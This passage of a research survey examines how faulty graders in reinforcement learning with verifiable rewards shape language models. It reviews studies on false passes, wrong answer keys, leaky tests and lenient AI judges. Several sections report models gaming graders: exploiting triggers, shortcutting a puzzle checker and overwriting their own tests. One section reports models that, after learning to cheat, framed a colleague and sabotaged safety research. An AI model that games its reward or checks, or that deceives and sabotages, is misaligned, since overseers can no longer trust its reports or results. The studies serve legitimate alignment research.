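### Tolerance on one side of the right answer

Egashira and colleagues ran an experiment in which "one-sided" means that the wrong answers a grader accepts are all too high or all too low. For example, a grader that accepts answers within 10% of a true value of 100 passes everything from 90 to 110. They cut such intervals in half and kept only the part above the true value, here 100 to 110, or only the part below it. Both the full and half intervals are one-sided in the sense used elsewhere in this discussion, because their only errors are false passes.

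The half interval accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the full interval and fails no right ones, so it is the better grader by f, J or any other count of errors. Yet it trained worse models, especially with OLMo, where the full interval produced a plateau and the half interval could produce a collapse. With both graders, nearly every answer eventually passed. The difference probably comes from how each grader shifts the policy's answers before then. The full interval gives the same reward to answers that are too high and answers that are too low, so their effects roughly cancel and the right value stays in the middle. The half interval rewards wrong answers on only one side of the right value, which moves the policy's answers toward that side.

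### Occasional access to a perfect grader

A perfect grader is often too expensive to use on every answer but can be used occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. For the faults that cause plateaus, doing this every tenth step was enough to recover most of the lost performance, though training took longer. For the "python" fault, doing it every tenth step only slightly slowed the collapse, while doing it every second step prevented it.

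These thresholds fit the results for the unreliable trigger. When a perfect grader is used on one step in ten, a "python" answer passes 90% of the time on average, a rate that honest work can hardly match. When a perfect grader is used on every second step, the "python" answer passes 50% of the time, and neither model exploited the fault at that rate.

In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty grader then passed everything and provided no training signal, so all further progress came from the steps with the perfect grader. Such a policy does good work, but training it further with the faulty grader wastes computing time, and that grader's verdicts no longer measure quality.

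A developer without a perfect grader might hope to spot the problem in the training data. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this is impossible in general. They consider a grader that makes only false passes. Let *a* be the share of outputs that pass and *b* the share of passing outputs that are bad. Good outputs then make up a(1 − b) of the total, and their share falls while the pass rate rises whenever

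a × (rate of increase of b) > (1 − b) × (rate of increase of a).

If the pass rate rises from 50% to 52% while the share of passing outputs that are bad rises from 20% to 22%, good outputs increase from 40% to 40.6% of all outputs. If the bad share rises to 24% instead, good outputs fall to 39.5%. The developer sees the same two-point improvement in the pass rate in both cases.

An increase in false passes tends to cause further increases, because their influence on each update is proportional to their share of all passing work. Moya and colleagues also find that a change that favours right answers over rejected ones may favour false passes over right answers, or the reverse. The spread of "add the first" alongside correct arithmetic seems to be a case where such a change favoured false passes.

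The impossibility result holds because the grader's verdicts, and hence the whole training run, would be identical whether all the passing answers were right or some were wrong. An alarm based only on the training record must therefore go off equally often in both cases, and no adjustment based on that record can be guaranteed to reduce bad passes without also reducing good work. The proof assumes no outside knowledge of what a right answer looks like. Someone who reads a "python" answer and redoes the sum supplies such knowledge. Moya and colleagues get around the limit this way, by auditing some of the passing answers for correctness and using the results to correct the policy's updates. In an experiment with a language model whose pass rate was rising while its correctness fell, the correction reversed the fall.

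### Faults that nobody planted

In the arithmetic experiments, the researchers chose the triggers, but other studies have used graders whose faults were not planted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with combinations of that checker and an AI judge. The rule-based checker rarely passes a wrong answer but rejects some correct ones because of their format. In the combined graders, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked every answer that the rules had rejected. The judge could correct false fails, but any wrong answer it accepted became a new false pass.

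They used an off-the-shelf judge and a version of the same judge that they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of good grading. On a fixed set of answers to problems from DeepscaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, the two combined graders looked almost the same:

| Grader | Right answers passed | Passed answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 93.5% | 99.5% |
| Rules and off-the-shelf judge | 96.8% | 98.6% |
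| Rules and fine-tuned judge | 97.3% | 98.3% |

When a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the fine-tuned judge, its reward shot up after about 450 steps. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a more reliable grader, and its verdicts showed no such improvement, then a large decline in the quality of the policy's work. The rewards from the rules alone, and from the rules with the off-the-shelf judge, stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout.

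The next table gives the best result from each run, so it doesn't show the collapse at the end. The first two rows are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last row gives scores on a test of graduate-level science. "Other trained judge" is general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that a different team trained.

| Training problems | Before training | Rules alone | Rules and other trained judge | Rules and fine-tuned judge |
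|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On the science questions, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge never scored above 35.9, slightly below its starting score, while training with a grader that rejected about half of all correct answers raised the score by five points. But combining the rules with the other trained judge beat the rules alone on all three sets of problems, so replacing some false fails with a few false passes helped as long as the policy did not learn to produce them.

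Luck may explain part of that success. In separate tests, the off-the-shelf judge and the other trained judge both accepted many worthless answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not capable enough to discover the off-the-shelf judge's weaknesses. If so, a stronger policy might find them. A judge that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did much better on the same tests. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the more reliable grader's.

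Gupta and Joshi describe further studies in which policies trained against AI judges collapsed onto empty or content-free outputs. Their survey also covers an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to exploit biases less related to the task.

Deterministic programs can have learnable false passes too, if they check something easier than what the developer wants. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to state a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

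A stricter checker gives the trains and cars new names and applies the answer again. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. Because a real rule passes both checkers, they differ only in their false passes, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B that differed only in which checker supplied the reward. When the usual checker supplied it, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The usual score then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off without collapsing, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used only one run per checker.

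They also looked for the shortcut in already released models. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, used it on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 mini used it on none of 1,000 puzzles at its lowest reasoning effort, on 32 at medium effort and on more than 80 at the highest. OLMo-3-32B never used it, but OLMo-3.1-32B, which had longer RLVR training, used it 13 times. No model without RLVR training took the shortcut, and some RLVR-trained models never did either. For the OpenAI models, this comparison relies on assumptions about how the company trained them.

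A model can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a study of number puzzles in which the model can overwrite its own tests, first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without training on these examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance levelled off. Models that had learned to cheat also did so on other programming benchmarks, though less often on harder ones.

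### From gamed grading to broader misbehaviour

Gaming learned on programming tasks might also spread to behaviour that has nothing to do with tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained them on tasks where the cheats worked. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models that learned to cheat went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes related work in which models trained on examples of low-stakes gaming later gamed new environments and sometimes misbehaved more broadly.

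Two teams have since repeated the experiment with openly available models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of AISI trained two OLMo and two GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs, but broader misbehaviour followed only inconsistently. In one test, a model acting as a trading assistant could gain influence by fabricating evidence against a human colleague. After this training, one OLMo model fabricated evidence in 27% of trials, while the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved hardly more than after training without working cheats. When the models instead learned about the cheats from synthetic documents, only the OLMo models learned to cheat, and one of them framed the colleague in 65% of trials.

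Some of this misbehaviour may not come from gaming. Two of the four models became measurably worse after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. The behaviour of the model with the 65% result also drifted in the same direction in a comparison run without working cheats.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The grader therefore erred in both directions, failing correct programs and passing programs that evaded the tests. Misbehaviour increased as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Repairing the loopholes also prevented the increase, which is good evidence that learning to cheat caused it.

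The spread also depended on how the prompt described cheating. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, whereas Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models. Teaching the model the same message beforehand through 56,000 synthetic documents made it speak favourably of cheating, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than models without this preparation. Its average scores across runs were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

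The prompts changed neither the grader nor the kind of output that earned a reward, so false passes alone do not explain the wider misbehaviour. The misbehaviour seems to depend on whether the model associates the rewarded behaviour with wrongdoing. A model that learns to begin its answers with "Certainly" may not make that association, and these experiments did not test faults of that kind.

It is uncertain how much gamed grading contributes to misbehaviour in commercial models. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, and it suspects that changes to its training environments are responsible.

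## Persistent errors that do little harm, and false fails that do much

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that persistent false passes hardly changed what models learned from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that developers use for training. Each exercise has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. These errors never average out, unlike the random flips that Plesner and colleagues redrew at each visit. The arithmetic experiments suggest that persistent false passes are the most worrying errors and that false fails do little harm. Zhang's result is the strongest evidence against the first of those claims.

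### Training on leaky tests

Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 exercises, varying only the tests that supplied the reward. One set of runs used the original MBPP tests, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+, a later project that generated about 105 per exercise. Both sets ran for 400 steps with the same five random seeds. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, specifying that a loss of up to 1.5 percentage points would count as minor. Zhang then used the extra tests to score the trained models on 292 programming tasks that were not in the training set.

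The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but scored 0.20 points lower on the new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Almost all of the additional reward was therefore inflation, and the model was about as good as the one trained on the stricter tests.

The bound is less reassuring given that training raised scores by only about two points overall (2.3 to 2.9 on the new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the others). A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

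The extra tests also made grading errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model's runs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57% contained real bugs, with an interval of 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected acceptable code, used inputs that the exercise did not allow, expected a different convention or hit a resource limit. The estimate fell from 69% as Zhang identified more of these problems with the tests. The experiment thus compared a grader that makes many false passes with one that makes fewer but adds some false fails, which may have narrowed the gap between them.

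Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results. The loss on new tasks again stayed under 1.5 points. Real bugs made up 45% of the apparent false passes for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, although Zhang audited the Llama programs less thoroughly.

### Old mistakes or new tricks

If a policy were learning to exploit the tests, false passes should become more common during training. They made up 14.5% of the main model's passing programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within chance. The share was also flat for Llama, and it fell for DeepSeek. Zhang then ran new 800-step training runs for these two models, with three seeds each, and again found no increase. The DeepSeek result is fairly firm, but for Llama the statistical test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

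Zhang infers that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. Two checks on the untrained models support this. For 9 of 11 recurring mistakes, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'. And 16 programs sampled per exercise before training were enough to predict where false passes would occur. On the 77 exercises identified as leaky from these samples, 46% of the main model's passing programs during training were false passes, compared with 2% on the other 173.

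The mistakes also had no trick in common. On the exercise that produced the most persistent false passes, all 55 buggy programs were different. A bug that passes one exercise's tests doesn't help on the next exercise, whereas a word such as "Certainly" works on every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to use it everywhere. Each bug also had few chances, since Zhang's totals imply 16 programs per step, or two groups of eight, which means each exercise came up only about three times in a 400-step run.

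Leaky tests also rewarded wrong programs mostly where the model had few correct ones to lose. On the leakiest exercises, only 15% of the groups with mixed verdicts contained a correct program, compared with 99% on clean exercises. A strict grader would have failed every program in most of those groups, and the model would have learned nothing from them under GRPO.

The average may not show all the damage. On the 47 new MBPP tasks whose original tests were leaky, the main model did 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests. But five tasks account for 60% of that difference, and DeepSeek did 1.39 points better. Zhang treats the finding as exploratory and makes no claims beyond models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and short runs. A more capable model might find a general way to pass weak tests, though these models showed no sign of doing so.

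### Wrong answer keys

A buggy MBPP program earns the same reward as a correct one. A wrong answer key is harsher, because it creates a false pass and a false fail at once. Suppose the answer to a question is 12 but the key says 15. Every correct answer fails, so m = 1 on that question, and f is the share of the policy's wrong answers that happen to be 15. The grader's power on that question is therefore

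J = 1 − f − 1 = −f.

If the policy answers 12 in 30% of its attempts, 15 in 20% and something else in the rest, f is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, and J is −0.29. Training on this question moves the policy towards 15, even if the grader is right about every other question and its overall J is close to 1. If the policy never answers 15, J is zero, every attempt fails and the policy learns nothing from the question.

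Some early evidence that wrong keys were nearly harmless came from a dataset in which some of the keys were right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a model on keys that were supposedly all wrong, and it came within 5% of the accuracy that correct keys produced on MATH-500. The keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang re-examined them in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that eight in a first sample of 20 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the checker had not recognised an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, compared these with the supposedly wrong keys by program and by AI judge, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of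 the data and left 12,769 problems with keys that really were wrong.

Trained on these, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, so any gain over the untrained model may have come mostly from formatting. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

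The model could easily match the wrong keys because they were its own mistakes, and it earned 149% more reward on them than on correct keys. Its responses also became shorter. When it had several attempts at each problem, the share it solved fell by up to 6.1 points from before training.

Gupta and Joshi classify these keys among the errors that a policy cannot exploit. That seems wrong under the definition used here, since the policy produced the rewarded mistakes and training reinforced them. But the policy could not carry a mistake over to the next question, which probably explains why accuracy declined gradually as the share of wrong keys rose, rather than collapsing as it did with the "python" fault.

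*Noisy Data is Destructive* concludes that no level of wrong keys is safe, while *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that models tolerate a considerable share of them. The second paper replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and in most settings results with up to 30% of keys wrong were close to those of clean training. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of keys wrong, but Llama got worse at 50%. Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same however many keys were wrong, a sign that it was learning the wrong answers. The two papers barely conflict at low error rates, because a loss of 1.5 points is measurable but small. At high rates, the outcome seems to depend on the model and the subject.

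### Separating the two halves of a wrong key

A wrong key causes false passes only if the policy sometimes gives the wrong answer that the key contains. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, used this to separate false passes from false fails when training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. In some runs, the wrong keys were strings the model was very unlikely to write, which left only false fails. In others, each wrong key was an incorrect answer the model had just given, which added a false pass. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model averaged 24.8.

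| Share of keys that are wrong | False fails only | False fails and false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Adding false passes always lowered the score, and with 90% wrong keys it left the model below its starting point. With 30% to 70% wrong keys, though, it lowered the score by less than two points, and most of the damage came from correct answers that earned no reward. The scores fall unevenly, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences. The false passes were also worse than those of a real answer key, which can't change to match the model's latest mistake.

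Even with half the keys wrong, the model at first became more accurate on wrongly keyed problems about as fast as on the others. Yang and colleagues attribute this to skills that carry over from the correctly keyed problems. In their analysis, correct answers gain ground on the wrongly keyed problems as long as the share of wrong keys is below

γC / (γC + W),

where C and W are the average strengths of the updates from correct and wrong keys, and γ measures how much learning on one problem helps with another. If C and W are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. A model that generalises well therefore tolerates more wrong keys. The analysis also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the one in the wrong key.

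One result doesn't fit this pattern. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answer keys, which a model should seldom match, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training. One possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. They used groups of 16, so when only one answer in a group passes, it gets an advantage of +3.9, and training strongly reinforces whatever produced the lucky match.

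The most practical evidence comes from answer keys with unintentional errors. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, found errors in 62% of them, and corrected these by hand. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected data. Training on the corrected data gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. The forward correction for known error rates did not reliably recover the loss. In the mathematics experiments it failed even with the true rates, probably because m varies so much between questions and is 1 wherever the key is wrong.

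### Correct answers that earn nothing

Ordinary answer checkers also produce false fails when the key is right. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected and had two stronger language models regrade them. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers to be correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not m. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

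False fails slow GRPO by leaving some groups without a single pass. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, but only 35% actually had none. On the other 15%, the model had solved the problem at least once in eight attempts and learned nothing from it. False fails are most likely to leave a group without a pass when it has only one or two correct answers, so they mainly reduce learning on hard questions.

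False fails do more harm when they are persistent. Suppose a checker rejects half of all correct answers, and a model answers half of its attempts correctly. If the rejections are random, about 90% of groups of eight attempts at a question still contain a pass. If the checker instead rejects every correct answer to half of the questions, only about 50% do. Random rejections matter less as the model improves, but persistent ones leave half of the questions useless however good the model becomes.

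Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, TinyV, to recheck whatever the rules rejected. It added 6% to the training time.

| Model and grader | Hard-to-check answers | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules alone | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules alone | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
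| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the improvement comes from the first benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. They also chose training problems on which the checker was known to err. The experiment therefore shows that false fails can limit a model's improvement on problems of this kind, but it probably overstates the gain on an ordinary training set.

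Developers often avoid false fails by training only on problems with simple numerical answers, but this can also lower scores. Models that Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 such problems averaged 49.2% and 56.6%, less than the models trained on hard-to-check problems graded by the faulty rules. The two sets of problems came from different collections, so ease of checking may not be the only reason for the difference.

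Rescuing rejected answers is also risky. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a fine-tuned judge used for the same purpose as TinyV ruined a policy. Xu and colleagues saw no collapse with TinyV, but they did not report how often it passes wrong answers, as Gupta and Joshi note.

In the extreme case, a grader fails every answer in one subject, such as chemistry. GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from, and Egashira and colleagues point out that training in that subject can do no more than plateau. The policy improves at chemistry only if skills carry over from other subjects. A grader that passed every chemistry answer would have the same effect, so the direction of the error makes no difference in this case.

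### Adapting to a harsh grader

A policy can often avoid a harsh grader's false fails by changing the form of its answers. Suppose a checker passes only correct answers that end in a box. Within a group, a correct boxed answer scores above a correct unboxed one, so training makes the box more common. As it spreads, fewer correct answers fail, m falls, and differences in reward depend more on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a policy learned to append a box to satisfy a popular checker.

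The process needs only a few early successes. In the arithmetic experiments where the checker rejected English, each step used 256 answers, and about 20% of the models' answers were correct at first. If one answer in 100 had been in another language, and these were as accurate as the rest, a correct answer would have passed about once every two steps. That rate is slow but enough to start the shift, which fits the long delay before those models recovered.

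The policy can adapt only when the grader requires the same answer form everywhere. If the grader requires an interval on one question and an inequality on the next, no single habit will work for both. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the share of answers that were wrongly rejected stayed high throughout training, averaging about 20%. The policy may also pick up unwanted habits, such as answering English questions in Chinese.

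### When a persistent false pass does damage

The contrast between MBPP's leaky tests and the "python" fault suggests that a persistent false pass does serious harm only if it meets three conditions.

First, the policy must be able to reach the trigger. It can become more able to do so as it improves, so a grader that looks safe at the start of training may not stay safe. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The share of wrong answers it passed, f, rose from 0.32 to 0.83, although the checker had not changed.

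The trigger must also earn more reward than the honest work it would displace. A bug that passes MBPP's tests earns no more than a correct program, so a model that can write the correct program gains nothing by writing the bug. False fails remove this protection, because a wrong answer key rewards a mistake over the right answer however skilled the policy is. Scarce rewards for honest work have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could overwrite their own evaluator. Attempts to do so failed at first and became rarer, then returned and succeeded, most readily when honest solutions were seldom rewarded.

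Finally, the behaviour needs time to spread, and how often it is rewarded matters more than how many steps the run lasts. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten runs against an AI judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into giving empty answers. An empty answer works on any question, so every group could reinforce it. Zhang's longest runs lasted 800 steps, but each exercise came up only about six times. A trick that worked on all 250 exercises would have had 250 times as many chances to be rewarded as a trick that worked on only one. Zhang's result is therefore weak evidence about a run that returns to a small set of weakly tested tasks hundreds of times.

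## Which way real graders lean

Training can exploit false passes only if the grader makes them. The fourth premise of the argument is that graders of hard-to-check work lean towards passing, meaning their false-pass rate f exceeds their false-fail rate m. Measurements support this for AI judges in most settings. Test suites written by people also often pass bad work, though some reject good work. Programs that match answers against a key lean towards rejecting, and so do tests written by AI models.

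### Measured error rates

Anyone who measures f and m must first establish which work is good, and how they do so affects the result. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was certainly wrong, but real models may seldom write answers in those forms. Huang and colleagues used real answers and took GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth, after comparing 1,000 of those verdicts with human judgements. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had experts label about 6,000 comments that language models had written on faulty student programs, then asked 14 models to judge the same comments.

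Other studies started from known answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) hid the answer key from AI judges and then used it to score them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared partial checks, such as a programming contest's few public tests, with the true verdicts. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) ran model-written tests on each task's reference patch, which is correct by definition. *Noise-corrected GRPO* made wrong answers by altering right ones.

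| Grader | Study | Work graded | f | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four answer checkers | Xin | At least 22,953 rewritten right answers per checker; 1,287 answers off by one | 0% for three, 16% for one | 5% to 46% |
| Rule-based answer checkers | Huang and colleagues | One model's answers to problems from four mathematics collections | – | 14% on average |
| Rule-based answer checker | Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
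| Published contest tests | Xu, He and colleagues | Two models' programs for three sets of problems | 9% to 18% | 0% by construction |
| Checks of format and basic constraints | Xu, He and colleagues | Two models' answers to logic puzzles | 44% to 65% | 0% by construction |
| Model-written tests | Rajan | 105 tests run on reference patches | – | 61.9% |
| 14 AI judges | Jain and colleagues | About 6,000 comments on 366 student programs | Mostly over 75% | Mostly under 4% |
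| AI judge | Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Two models judging their own answers | Xu, He and colleagues | Olympiad problems | 88% to 91% | Under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | Zhou and colleagues | Mathematics answers by a weak and a strong model | 32% (weak), 83% (strong) | – |
| AceMath-7B reward model | *Noise-corrected GRPO* | 747 right and 747 altered answers to school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
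| Llama3.1-8B reward model | *Noise-corrected GRPO* | The same | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B reward model | *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Right and altered programs | 53% | 23.3% |
| Four software maintainers | METR | Human patches that projects had already merged | – | About 32% |

A dash means the study gives no such rate. The m for models judging their own answers is derived from other shares the study reports. The two MATH-500 rows come closest to a fair comparison between types of grader because they use the same benchmark. The rule-based checker never passed a wrong answer there, while the AI judge passed a third of the wrong answers.

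### Answer checkers

Wrong answers rarely match the key by accident, so answer checkers make few false passes. How often they fail correct answers depends heavily on the software. Two configurations of one library disagreed on half of Xin's rewrites. The checker that accepts some off-by-one answers never rejected a correct rewrite it could read, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the correct rewrites. In training, a crash that earns no reward has the same effect as a rejection.

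False fails also become more common as the subject becomes less uniform. In Huang and colleagues' tests, m reached 22% on the hardest mathematics collection and 53% on general science questions. Xu and colleagues found in the TinyV study that a common checker had rejected correct responses to 42% of 95,000 questions.

### Test suites

Published contest tests caught most wrong programs, but most of the programs that passed could still be wrong. On one set of difficult problems, only 12% of a model's wrong programs passed the tests. But the model wrote so few correct programs that 65% of those that passed were wrong.

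Tests for larger software projects are harder to assess, because nobody has a complete list of what a patch should do. Rajan had AI models look for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference patch. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, or 32% when the prompt left out an excerpt of the reference patch. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, Sonnet 4 found one for between two and four of 16 tasks. An earlier version of the audit gave 28.6% for SWE-bench Verified, but that figure included three tasks whose tests accepted only the correct fix. Other papers still quote similar figures.

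These percentages count tasks where a deliberate search found at least one wrong patch that passed, even if the tests would have caught nearly every other wrong patch, so none of them is f. A difference in behaviour may also be harmless. The tests accepted a Sonnet 4 patch that behaved differently on an input mentioned in the task description for only 8.2% of the tasks, compared with 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

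Ordinary attempts exploit the same gaps much less often. Rajan examined 873 passing patches used to train an open coding model, and AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong. The share was 5.4% in R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% in a more recent collection. It was 0.9% among 1,344 passing patches on the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, although a separate audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts there. The two audits used different attempts and different standards of proof, and Rajan's figure is a lower bound. Even so, attacks found flaws in far more tasks than ordinary work did. Training that rewards whatever passes also searches for ways to pass, so the low rates among ordinary patches do not show how a policy would behave after long training on the same tests.

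Human-written tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Model-written tests did worse in Rajan's own experiment, where 65 of 105 failed the reference patch, typically because of a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour. The older Sonnet 4 wrote these tests, which covered only a handful of tasks. Running each new test on the reference patch catches these errors. With that check, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set.

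### AI judges and reward models

The leniency that Jain and colleagues measured is easy to miss because only 7.6% of the comments were invalid. A judge that rejected 4% of the valid comments and passed 75% of the invalid ones would agree with the experts 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92% for a judge that passed everything. The strictest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones, more than any other judge. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones were not consistently more reliable.

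Many developers now use AI judges with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good response should meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared five such judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models. The percentages below are shares of all judgements, so they are not f and m.

| Judge | Medical: passed by judge alone | Medical: failed by judge alone | Science: passed by judge alone | Science: failed by judge alone |
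|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All five judges passed more than the panel did in both subjects. The lean was small for the strongest judges and extreme for the weakest. A small difference could also arise with equal f and m if the responses failed more criteria than they met. The panel can also make mistakes, though its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

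An accurate judge can still pass poor work if the rubric omits what is wrong with it. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model covered more of the listed points but had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical answers. When judges from two model families compared pairs of answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two pairs out of three and the other in nearly all of them. But both judges preferred the trained model's writing and dialogue, so the damage varied by subject.

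AceMath-7B is the clearest exception to the rule that learned graders are lenient, since it passed 2% of wrong answers and failed 39.2% of right ones. The way it was measured weakens the exception. The experimenters chose the passing score, and with a lower cutoff the grader would have failed fewer right answers and passed more wrong ones. Also, the wrong answers were right answers with altered numbers, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

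AceMath was strict and had a higher J than the Llama-based reward model (0.59 versus 0.46), but policies trained with it did worse when noise was not corrected. A small Llama policy reached 52.5% with AceMath and 64.0% with the Llama-based model, and a small Qwen policy reached 70.9% with AceMath and 72.6% with the Llama-based model. As in the arithmetic experiments, error rates measured before training predicted the results poorly.

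### Why graders are lenient

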